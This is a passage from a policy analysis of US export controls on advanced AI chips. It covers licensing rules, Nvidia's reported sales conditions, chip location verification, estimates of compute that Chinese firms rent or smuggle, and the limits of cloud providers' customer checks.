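The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, started from a licence requirement for the whole world and then made exceptions. Patel and colleagues divide the countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies had nearly free access for their own companies. Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo were effectively barred. Every other country, from Singapore to Yemen, was in the middle group, where buyers had three main ways to get chips:

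- **Low-volume exception:** A customer could use the annual exemption for up to 1,699 H100-equivalents after notifying BIS.
- **Country cap:** Larger buyers had to share 49,901 H100-equivalents per country for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. A government could double its country's cap by agreeing to align its export controls with those of the United States.
- **Approved operators:** BIS could approve trusted companies to build data centres outside the cap.

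There were two kinds of approval. A "universal" operator had to come from the United States or one of the 18 allies and could build in many countries. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its advanced compute in that top group and no more than 7 per cent in any one country in the middle group. A "national" operator could install up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in a single country, phased in over time.

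Approved operators had continuing duties after the chips arrived. They had to report their inventory to BIS twice a year, so BIS could have compared an operator's reported stock with what suppliers had shipped to it. National operators also had to disclose their customers. All approved operators had to be free of ties to foreign military and intelligence users, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile.

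In the Malaysian example, none of the three companies is an approved operator. The first could buy its 1,000 H100s under the low-volume exception, so BIS would be notified of the sale but would not review it. Each resale would need its own licence or exception. If the second company ignored this requirement, BIS would have the first buyer's name and would have to trace the chips from there.

Patel and colleagues call the low-volume exception a loophole because smugglers could keep buying small amounts, though they would leave more of a paper trail. Purchases under the exception did not count towards the country cap. Thirty companies that each bought the maximum could have brought in 50,970 H100-equivalents in one year, more than the three-year cap.

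The main objection was that the rule restricted friendly countries in order to stop China. Singapore can buy American F-35 fighter jets, yet the rule put it in the same group as Yemen. Patel and colleagues calculated that one cloud company could use up a country's entire cap with a cluster of 20,000 GB200s, costing around $1 billion. Defenders replied that most orders were small enough for the exception and that a friendly government could double its cap. But an exception that covers more orders also gives smugglers more of the market to hide in.

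### Licences for particular countries

BIS replaced the worldwide system with licences for places where it considers diversion more likely. Since 19 November 2026, anyone who sends advanced chips or servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within one of those countries, has needed a licence. As WilmerHale points out, this applies whatever the chips are for, so a hospital network in Jakarta falls under the same requirement as a cloud company.

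BIS reviews applications case by case. It considers US national security and foreign policy, how well the country enforces its own export controls, and whether its officials cooperate with BIS. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

The United Arab Emirates is also covered, but on easier terms. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate licence requirement for the country, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain pre-approved companies. A&O Shearman links this to a rule of July 2026 that gave the Emirates more favourable treatment, and reports that BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of approval. A pre-approved company could therefore receive chips without a licence but could not use the exception to resell them to anyone who is not pre-approved.

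Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the licence in the five countries, as long as the supplier reports to BIS every month. According to National Law Review, each report is due on the first business day of the following month and must include:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product, its export classification and its TPP
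- the quantity and the date

These reports would let BIS see, for example, that an American company had received 10,000 chips for a Malaysian site that could power only 4,000. They are less useful for finding chips that leave the site later, because each report covers only the delivery, not what remains six months later.

This design does more than the AI Diffusion Rule in the Malaysian example. The supplier needs a licence for the first sale, and each Malaysian company needs one to transfer the chips to the next, even though the chips stay in the country. The second company can't claim that resale was somebody else's responsibility. But a dishonest reseller can simply not apply for a licence, and BIS would then learn about the resale only if an investigator found the chips.

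The licence requirement for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia predates the country licences, and BIS restated it in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The country licences add a review of local buyers with no visible link to China, such as the first two companies in the example.

The obvious complaint is that it is unfair for a Malaysian cloud company with a clean record to need a licence when an American competitor next door can receive the same chips by filing a monthly report. BIS can answer that it has far more power over a company headquartered in the United States, and that it will take a country's own enforcement into account. These terms give Malaysia a reason to cooperate. The Star's *Chipping away at DC confidence* (2025) reported that the country had already introduced permits for AI chip exports in 2025. Still,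 an American address is a weak guarantee, since Hsu ran his company from Houston.

### Conditions in the supplier's contract

A supplier can also pass restrictions down the chain by making them a condition of sale. The best-known example is Nvidia's reported 51 per cent rule, which requires cloud companies worldwide to do most of their business with customers outside China. The Financial Times reported the rule on 3 November 2026, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Nvidia's sales teams passed on the condition by word of mouth, with no written notice, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the rule when AFP asked.

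Because Nvidia's limit is a percentage, it lets large providers rent far more chips to Chinese customers than small ones can. A company that rented out 100,000 H100s could let Chinese customers use 49,000 of them, about 65 times the number that triggers a licence requirement under section 744.24. A company with 1,000 H100s would break Nvidia's condition if it rented 600 to Chinese customers, even though that is below BIS's threshold. The reports also differ on whether Nvidia counts a provider's revenue or the services it sells, and the two measures could give different results if Chinese customers paid higher prices.

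The duty falls on the cloud company, and Nvidia enforces it by refusing to supply more chips. This gives Nvidia power over a company that plans to expand, but much less over the second and third Malaysian companies in the example, which have never bought anything from Nvidia. To reach them, Nvidia would have to make its customers put the same condition into every resale contract and require each buyer to do so too. Even then, a contract normally binds only those who agree to it, and a spoken condition is especially hard to pass on accurately.

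Legal 500 expects suppliers to ask distributors and resellers for more documents about end users, partly because the Commerce Department's request to Nvidia covered indirect sales. According to TechRadar, Nvidia has cut the number of Asian companies that can buy its AI chips by more than half in 2026. This leaves Nvidia with fewer resale chains to follow.

Cloud companies can reasonably object that a private supplier is setting trade policy without publishing its rules or allowing appeals. A Singapore provider told the Financial Times that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business". Asked about the report, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman called for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment".

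A supplier can act on suspicion, and much sooner than a government. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list 17 months before BIS moved to put it on the Entity List. That speed is useful only if the supplier also applies its decision to the customer's affiliates and intermediaries, and the reported shipments to Speedmatrix are a reason to doubt that Nvidia did. A government that relied on Nvidia's judgement would also be trusting a company that earns money from the sales it is supposed to refuse.

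### Checking where the chip is

Location verification relies less on what sellers report. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether somebody had illegally diverted a chip. Chip makers would also have to report credible signs of diversion to the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

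The bill leaves the method open, and the options include inspections, company statements and "pings", which are signals exchanged with the chip itself (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). A company statement is the cheapest option but the least useful against smuggling, because the person who ships the chips to China could also sign a false statement.

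A ping can work by timing. A trusted computer sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key, so that another machine cannot answer in its place. The time this takes gives a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = reply time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays. If the chip doesn't reply at all, it may be in China, or its owner may have unplugged it for repairs.

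In the Malaysian example, the chips would keep responding from Malaysia through both resales. BIS would not learn about the resales, but it would know roughly where the chips were without relying on the resellers' honesty. When the third company shipped the chips to China, their responses would slow down or stop. BIS would then know which chips to look for, but it would still have to find out who had moved them.

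Location verification doesn't help against remote access. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, the chips are still where they should be. The requirement would also miss chips already installed abroad that stay with the same owner, because it applies only when somebody exports or transfers a chip. Location verification can therefore supplement controls on rental but can't replace them.

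Inspections are less reliable if owners know when they will happen, because owners can move or borrow equipment beforehand. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out that the March 2026 text provides for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random. The boxed servers at Megaspeed's Malaysian site raised the related worry that equipment present during an inspection might be moved soon afterwards. Pings could reduce both problems by checking chips between visits.

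The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Huang has since told the Senate that Nvidia has deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect smuggling, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

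The bill's wording partly answers the industry's complaint. In the text Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department has up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement, and must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. If pings were not ready by that day, the department could choose inspections. The same flexibility means the bill could end up requiring very little.

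The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. In July, senators moved to include it and two other chip measures in the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put all three in the final version. Eastland's sources described the changes to the measures as minimal. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as Congress has done every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

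## Does restricting one channel move activity to another?

Supporters of wider rules expect a restricted company to look for another source of compute. If it can't buy chips, it may rent them, and if it can't rent them, it may turn to smugglers or Chinese chip makers. How far the rules must reach depends on how much of the lost compute these companies replace.

### The displacement rate

The displacement rate puts a number on this:

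displacement rate = rise in other channels caused by the restriction ÷ fall in the restricted channel

At a rate of 0, the restriction stops the activity completely. At a rate of 1, companies replace everything they lose.

Take an example with invented numbers. Chinese companies would have bought 100,000 H100s over two years, but a ban cuts this to 20,000, so purchases fall by 80,000. Over the same two years:

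- rentals abroad rise by 40,000
- smuggling rises by 12,000
- purchases of Chinese-made chips rise by the equivalent of 8,000

The other channels have grown by 60,000, which gives a displacement rate of 60,000 ÷ 80,000, or 75 per cent. But this attributes every extra rental to the ban. If the companies were growing and would have rented 30,000 more chips anyway, the ban caused only 10,000 of the new rentals. The displaced total is then 30,000 and the rate is 37.5 per cent. Nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the ban, so the accuracy of any measured rate depends on an estimate of what they would have done.

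The rate can also overstate what companies recover, because a rented chip may be worth less to them than one they own. Chinese developers who rented Blackwell chips found renting expensive and awkward, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* (Tom's Hardware).

### Estimates of rented and smuggled compute

No official figures exist for how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that it asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. It therefore made its own estimate, as did King (2026) in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis for the newsletter The Substrate. The most detailed estimate of smuggling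 is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centres.

| Channel | Source and date | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | Range | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | King, May 2026 | 670,000, as a lower bound | Up to 9 million | Reported rentals, possibly including some that had not begun |
| Rented abroad | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Possible capacity at known clusters, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
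| Smuggled | Epoch AI, April 2026 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Chips physically moved into China by the end of 2025 |
| Smuggled | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | The same, with different assumptions |

King reaches her upper bound by subtraction. Companies bought about 20 million H100-equivalents of the leading American designers' AI chips from 2022 to the end of 2025. She removes sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which leaves 16 million. She then removes the compute that American frontier developers use, which leaves about 11 million, and sorts through Nvidia's smaller customers to reach 9 million. That figure covers all the compute on the rental market, so it is the most Chinese companies could have rented.

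Her lower bound comes from press reports and company documents about what Chinese companies actually rent. She thinks the true figure is probably close to that bound if the reports are accurate. She describes compute in Malaysia that China "is renting, or will be renting", so some of the chips may not have been running yet. IAPS used the same figure in its brief on RASA.

ChinaTalk ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and records the totals. The main inputs were ranges for the compute at overseas clusters that serve Chinese companies. The largest uncertainty was a cluster for ByteDance and Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. The multiplier is a judgement, and another author could reasonably have chosen one that changed the result by several hundred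 thousand chips. King's figure is similar, but both estimates rely on public reports about Chinese companies' rentals, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a revised estimate published in November 2026, puts China's rented compute at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, counting only installed chips in clusters of more than 2,000. That is a third of the compute that China could use to train frontier models. Rental makes up about a fifth of China's compute of every kind, compared with more than a third in the April estimate. The model changed between the two estimates, so the lower share does not mean that companies were renting less.

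The revision also casts doubt on the April figure. ChinaTalk calculates that sites with probably Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. If 1.2 million were installed by November, only about 500,000 would have been running at the start of the year. The April estimate of just over a million therefore probably included chips that had not yet arrived, or was too high.

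The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected China's rented compute to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. It expected China's total compute to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. The 2027 figures include planned capacity. The institute made this forecast in October 2026, before BIS restricted rental.

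The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many chips China would need for its chatbots, business software, video generation and model training. Its estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents matches the first part's total for all channels, but it assumes that 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment. At 10 per cent the estimate would be 5.6 million, and at 30 per cent 1.9 million, so the match could easily be luck.

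Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. The first starts with the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI adjusts this total down for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year, which gives about 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000.

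Both approaches rely on uncertain inputs. Two cases, Megaspeed and Super Micro, account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversion, and no court has ruled on either. Epoch AI's range for Megaspeed starts at zero. The share of smuggling that is detected is also a guess. Epoch AI put it at about 25 per cent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. If investigators had confirmed 200,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 2 million at a 10 per cent detection rate and 250,000 at 80 per cent.

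These figures measure how much compute a channel holds, not how much a rule added to it, so none of them is a displacement rate. Epoch AI does estimate yearly smuggling, at 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier controls. Chinese buyers had acquired about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s since 2024. If those purchases are taken as the sales lost to the restriction, dividing the 321,000 rise in smuggling by them gives a displacement rate of nearly 150 per cent.

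That figure is too high to believe. Some of the smuggling took place before April, and the much faster Blackwell chips were first reaching the market. The H20 is also better at running finished models than its H100-equivalent rating suggests. The United States lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports, so American rules explain only part of the lost sales. Epoch AI says only that changes in the controls partly drove the increase in smuggling, and the data don't support a stronger conclusion.

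### Whether rental followed the rules

Chinese companies were renting restricted chips within months of the first controls. Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls* cites a March 2023 Financial Times report that iFlytek, a voice-recognition company, was renting access to Nvidia's A100s. The US had blacklisted iFlytek in 2019, so the company had a reason to rent earlier than most Chinese companies.

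The October 2023 rule therefore did not start the practice, but it gave more companies a reason to adopt it. In the year before, Nvidia had sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower chip-to-chip connections. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of these before BIS restricted them. According to the National Law Review article, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand moved up the ranking of chip importers as controls on China tightened. The article gives no figures, and some of those imports may have gone on to China.

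After the April 2025 restriction on the H20, Alibaba and ByteDance trained more of their models abroad, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TechSpot. A data-centre executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and a lawful arrangement. But ByteDance had been renting H100s in Malaysia from the cloud company Aolani since February 2025, Tom's Hardware reports, so the H20 restriction could not have caused that contract.

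It may have contributed to ByteDance's later deal with Aolani for 36,000 Blackwells, but ByteDance also had another reason to rent them. Nvidia could not sell Blackwells to China, so a Chinese developer that wanted the newest chips had to rent or smuggle them even while it could still buy H20s. The deal also shows that a contract can far exceed the hardware in operation. The planned cluster was worth around $2.5 billion, but Aolani told the Wall Street Journal that it was operating with roughly $100 million of equipment.

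Long contracts make it even harder to use timing to link deals to particular restrictions. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned compute for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Tencent agreed to its Japanese deal in December 2025, eight months after the H20 restriction, but the negotiations could have begun well before. The 700,000 H100-equivalents that Johor and Batam added in 2026 came online while Washington was slightly loosening its rules on sales to China, so they must reflect earlier decisions, general growth in demand, or both.

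ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to BIS to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would provide nearly as much compute as the newsletter thinks all Chinese companies rent. Two large renters would evidently have preferred to own at least some of their chips, as we would expect if restrictions on sales were pushing companies to rent.

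The clearest link between a rule and a search for chips comes from the days before the November 2026 rule. Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed people. One large Chinese cloud provider had discussed this internally, and smaller developers were considering approaching providers in Southeast Asia. Two of the people said grey-market traders in China were stockpiling restricted chips for the same reason, according to a longer version of the report in the Hindustan Times. The companies told Reuters' sources why they were acting, whereas import figures don't show motives. But the report names no completed deals, so it doesn't show whether the companies secured capacity abroad.

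Since the rule appeared, companies have lost compute faster than they have replaced it. Oracle had already cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials expressed concern. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that everyone now had less advanced compute. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, may have to delay its GLM-5.5 model into 2027. If Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of every six months, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

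Some Chinese AI companies are exploring data centres in the United States and Europe for replacement computing capacity, using local entities with no obvious ties to China, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Industry insiders told the Journal that this would be risky and that clusters large enough for training would be hard to find. They also said that smugglers had supplied enough Nvidia Blackwell chips for several large clusters in China, but far fewer than developers need.

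This evidence suggests a displacement rate well below 1 in the first few weeks. The rate could rise later, because finding a new provider takes time. The losses could also grow once the transition period for existing rentals ends in February 2027. Lau and the other executives also have some reason to emphasise the damage, because it gives investors an explanation for late products.

ChinaTalk modelled the rule's effect. It estimates that by the end of 2028, each 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule stops would delay China in reaching a given level of frontier compute by a little more than a month. Stopping half would delay it by about six months. But ChinaTalk had to assume how much compute will leak through intermediaries and how many licences BIS will grant. These assumptions account for about half of the uncertainty in its results, so the model shows why displacement matters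 but doesn't measure it.

### Other reasons for Southeast Asia's boom

Malaysia would probably have built many data centres even without US export controls. Singapore, the region's established hub, is short of land and power. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and when it reopened applications in 2022 it offered little capacity. Operators could build in Johor instead, a few kilometres from their customers in Singapore.

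In Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026), data-centre specialist Chen Jingwei attributes the Chinese expansion in Southeast Asia to demand from local online shopping, supportive governments and the US chip ban. ByteDance also needs servers in the region for TikTok, regardless of US rules. In 2026, Thailand approved a $24.8 billion TikTok infrastructure project. American hyperscalers are putting more than $21 billion into AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

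In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta then had worldwide. He thought Microsoft and others accounted for some of it, but ByteDance and other Chinese companies for a lot (ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*). The figure covers power for every kind of computing, so it doesn't show how many advanced AI chips the sites held.

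Singapore's limits explain why a company would build a data center in Johor instead of Singapore, but they don't explain well why it would contain advanced chips, since a developer can train a model almost anywhere with enough power. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) argue in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* that Oracle's business with ByteDance triggered Johor's rise as an AI hub. An industry insider told Yicai Global that the region could not use all its AI output if it were unable to serve China. So Chinese demand was clearly important, but it is much less clear how much of it would have stayed in China if Nvidia had been free to sell there.

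To separate a rule's effect from general growth, a researcher could compare Chinese companies with similar companies that the rule did not affect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese companies' rentals in Malaysia rise from 100,000 to 300,000 H100s after a ban on sales, while those of Japanese and Korean companies double. Without the ban, the Chinese rentals might also have doubled, to 200,000. The ban would then account for the remaining 100,000, if nothing else affected only the Chinese companies.

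A convincing estimate would need:

- the date of each contract, the date the chips started running and the customer's ultimate parent
- records from long enough before the rule to show whether companies rented early because they saw it coming
- figures for smuggling and Chinese-made chips over the same period, to capture the other places that activity could go

The November 2026 rule offers a better chance than earlier ones to test whether activity moves, because it covers data centres abroad but not those in the United States. If Chinese companies' rentals fell in Malaysia and rose in Virginia, while other customers' rentals did neither, that would be good evidence of displacement. Cloud companies have the billing records for such a study, but no law requires them to share those records.

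Even then, the result would be harder to interpret because Nvidia has reportedly limited its business with Chinese customers and has halted shipments to Southeast Asia. Chinese rentals there might have fallen in 2027 even if BIS had done nothing.

### Chinese-made chips

A Chinese company that loses access to American chips can also buy from Huawei or a smaller Chinese maker. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that these makers had supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei's Ascend chips accounted for more than three-quarters of that. The estimate starts from data on each company's chip shipments, so it is firmer than the figures for rental and smuggling. The main uncertainty is how much work a Chinese chip does in practice compared with an H100.

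Chinese makers' large share of chip sales inside China does not show that they could replace the compute that companies rent abroad. They are on track to take nearly 90 per cent of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026, according to TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026). But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, it would supply only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. The two figures are compatible because Nvidia sells little in China and a great deal elsewhere.

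ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* projects that Huawei will make 300,000 to 600,000 of its main chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. It rates the 910C as slightly worse for training than the H20 and equivalent to about 0.77 H100s. A year's output would therefore equal 230,000 to 460,000 H100s, between a fifth and two-fifths of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent. Most of Huawei's chips already have buyers. The Wall Street Journal gives a higher figure for Huawei's latest chip, around 750,000, but reports that this is also far short of demand.

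Huawei already sells everything it can make, so extra orders from companies that have lost their rentals cannot raise its output quickly. Over a year or so, how much activity moves to Chinese-made chips therefore depends much more on factory capacity than on demand. The tightest limit may be memory rather than processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that the Chinese foundry SMIC could make several million Ascend dies, the bare silicon at the centre of each chip. But a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, and ServerNews reports that Epoch AI considers the shortage of this memory the main obstacle.

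Some large clusters already run on Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, with Ascend 910Cs equivalent to about 123,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates this from satellite images and a model of the site's cooling equipment, and projects growth to the equivalent of 388,000 H100s by the third quarter of 2027. Huawei's own site in the same region has the equivalent of about 81,000 (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026)). Both sites were running before the rental rule, so they are evidence of what Chinese chips can do, but not evidence that the rule moved activity to those chips.

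It may soon become clearer how well Huawei's Ascend chips can replace Nvidia's. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Ascend chips, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. If the model is competitive, other developers will have less reason to pay for smuggled or rented Nvidia chips. Huawei has also brought forward its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to early 2027.

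Losing American chips could lead Chinese companies to invest more in domestic ones over several years. Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China told the Wall Street Journal that tighter controls could have this effect, but expected it to take a while. Beijing was already pressing companies to buy Chinese chips before the rental rule, so even a large increase in Chinese chip output would not by itself show that the rule had caused it.

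### A measured parallel in offshore banking

Economists have better data on what happens when governments restrict some tax havens but not others. In 2009 the G20 countries pressed havens to sign treaties on sharing bank information. Each treaty covered one pair of countries, such as France and Switzerland, and let a government request details about a taxpayer it already suspected.

In *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) studied the effects of tax havens' treaties with other countries. They used Bank for International Settlements data on how much money the residents of each country hold in each haven. Because havens signed treaties with different countries at different times, the economists could compare deposits that a treaty had just covered with deposits that no treaty covered yet. This comparison accounted for events that affected both groups, such as the financial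 crisis.

A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11 per cent. The owners mostly moved the money to havens that had no treaty with their country, rather than bringing it home. Total offshore wealth stayed roughly the same, so the displacement rate was close to 1. Most deposits did not move, perhaps because their owners thought a request was unlikely or had already hidden behind shell companies.

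Governments then agreed on a wider system, the Common Reporting Standard, which around 100 countries and territories have joined. Tax authorities have automatically exchanged account information under it since 2017, and no longer need to suspect the account's owner. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) compared deposits before and after the standard took effect, and found that it reduced deposits in offshore centres by about 14 per cent. The paper also found signs that some of the money had moved to the United States, which had not joined. *Hidden Treasure* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019), written for the International Monetary Fund, estimated a larger fall of about 25 per cent.

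In the banking studies, money moved to the places that the rules left out, which supports covering many countries at once. The November 2026 rule has a similar gap in the same country. But a depositor can move a million dollars to another haven in a day, whereas a developer that loses access to 10,000 linked chips has to find another data centre with 10,000 to spare. So displacement should be slower for compute, and smaller while chips are scarce. Also, a treaty only raised the risk of being caught, while a refused licence makes a rental illegal.

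The bank data have limits too. They record the immediate owner of an account, so money that a French saver holds through a Panamanian company is attributed to Panama. They also leave out shares and bonds. Economists can still use them to track deposits moving from one haven to another each quarter, whereas nobody collects comparable data on who rents AI chips.

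## Can customer checks see through intermediaries and split orders?

Cloud providers hold the billing records that a study of displacement would need, but those records name whoever signed the contract, who may not be the real user. The November 2026 rule depends on where the real user is headquartered. Oversight schemes also depend on what that user is doing and how much compute it uses in total. A provider has to establish each of these facts separately, and some are much easier than others.

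### Who is behind the customer?

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks a Norwegian data centre operator for 1,000 H100s. The operator first looks the company up in Singapore's company register and asks who owns its shares. If the owner is another company, the operator asks the same about that company, and continues until it reaches individuals, a government or a publicly listed company. At each step it also asks who can appoint the directors, because someone can control a company without owning most of it. It then finds out where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

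Providers already collect names, bank details, tax numbers and internet addresses, but Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this. They suggest that providers adopt a banking practice called enhanced due diligence for their few largest customers. It can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer and the people who ultimately own it.

A $50,000 investigation would be affordable for a large rental. Renting 758 H100s at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $13 million a year, so the investigation would add less than half a per cent. It would not be worth the money for a customer renting eight chips.

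Providers should have little trouble linking a subsidiary to a well-known parent, such as ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary to ByteDance. Partial ownership is harder. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 40 per cent of the customer. Multiplying the two gives an indirect stake of 24 per cent, just below the 25 per cent ownership level in the January 2024 proposal. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which may be the customer's largest shareholder. A provider that looked only at percentages would miss this, which is why both the 2024 proposal and the November 2026 rule also cover control.

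A spin-off can pass an ownership check with genuine documents. If a Chinese developer sells its Singapore office to the managers, the new company no longer has a Chinese parent, but it may still employ the same engineers and earn most of its money from its former owner. A provider would have to look at the company's history and main contracts to notice these ties. Megaspeed, for example, began as the Singapore unit of a Chinese business.

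When a reseller signs the contract, the provider has to rely on the reseller's checks. The rule covers access through an intermediary (National Law Review, 2026), so a provider can't treat the reseller as the final user. Each extra reseller makes the information less reliable. If three resellers each passed on accurate information nine times out of ten, the provider would get accurate information about 73 per cent of the time.

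The hardest case for customer checks involves no hidden owner. A Japanese company could rent chips, train a model under contract and deliver the weights to a restricted company. The November 2026 rule covers this arrangement, but accurate ownership documents would not reveal it. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) accordingly advises companies to ask who benefits from the computing as well as who signs for it.

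No company register lists who will receive a model. A provider can require the customer to state in writing whom it is working for, and can consider whether a company of that size would need so much compute for its own business. If the customer lies convincingly, the provider may learn the truth only after the restricted company has the weights and has released a product.

### What banks' experience suggests

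Customer checks have a more mixed record in finance than *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests when it calls checks on compute "a natural extension" of their success there. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until the government enforced them, and that compliance cost financial institutions about $40 billion in 2022.

The falls of about 14 and 25 per cent in offshore deposits after automatic reporting began give some idea of what better information can achieve. Most of the money stayed, but some of it was probably lawful and declared, so the amount that stayed does not measure how many checks failed. The figures also do not show how often banks recorded the wrong owner, which a rule-maker for compute would most like to know.

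Compute providers have an easier task than banks in one respect, because few customers need thousands of chips. A provider can spend days checking each one, while a bank has to screen millions of accounts with software. But the low threshold in the November 2026 rule covers many more customers than Egan and Heim had in mind, and careful investigation becomes less realistic as that number grows.

### What a provider can see without reading customer data

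Heim and colleagues compared privacy policies and interviewed six companies between October 2023 and February 2024 to find out what records providers keep. They sorted the records by how readily providers can get them and how easily customers can distort them.

| Record | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it | Who the customer claims to be |
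| Chips rented and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly, if at all | The most compute the customer could have used |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed | Which machines work together, and on what kind of task |
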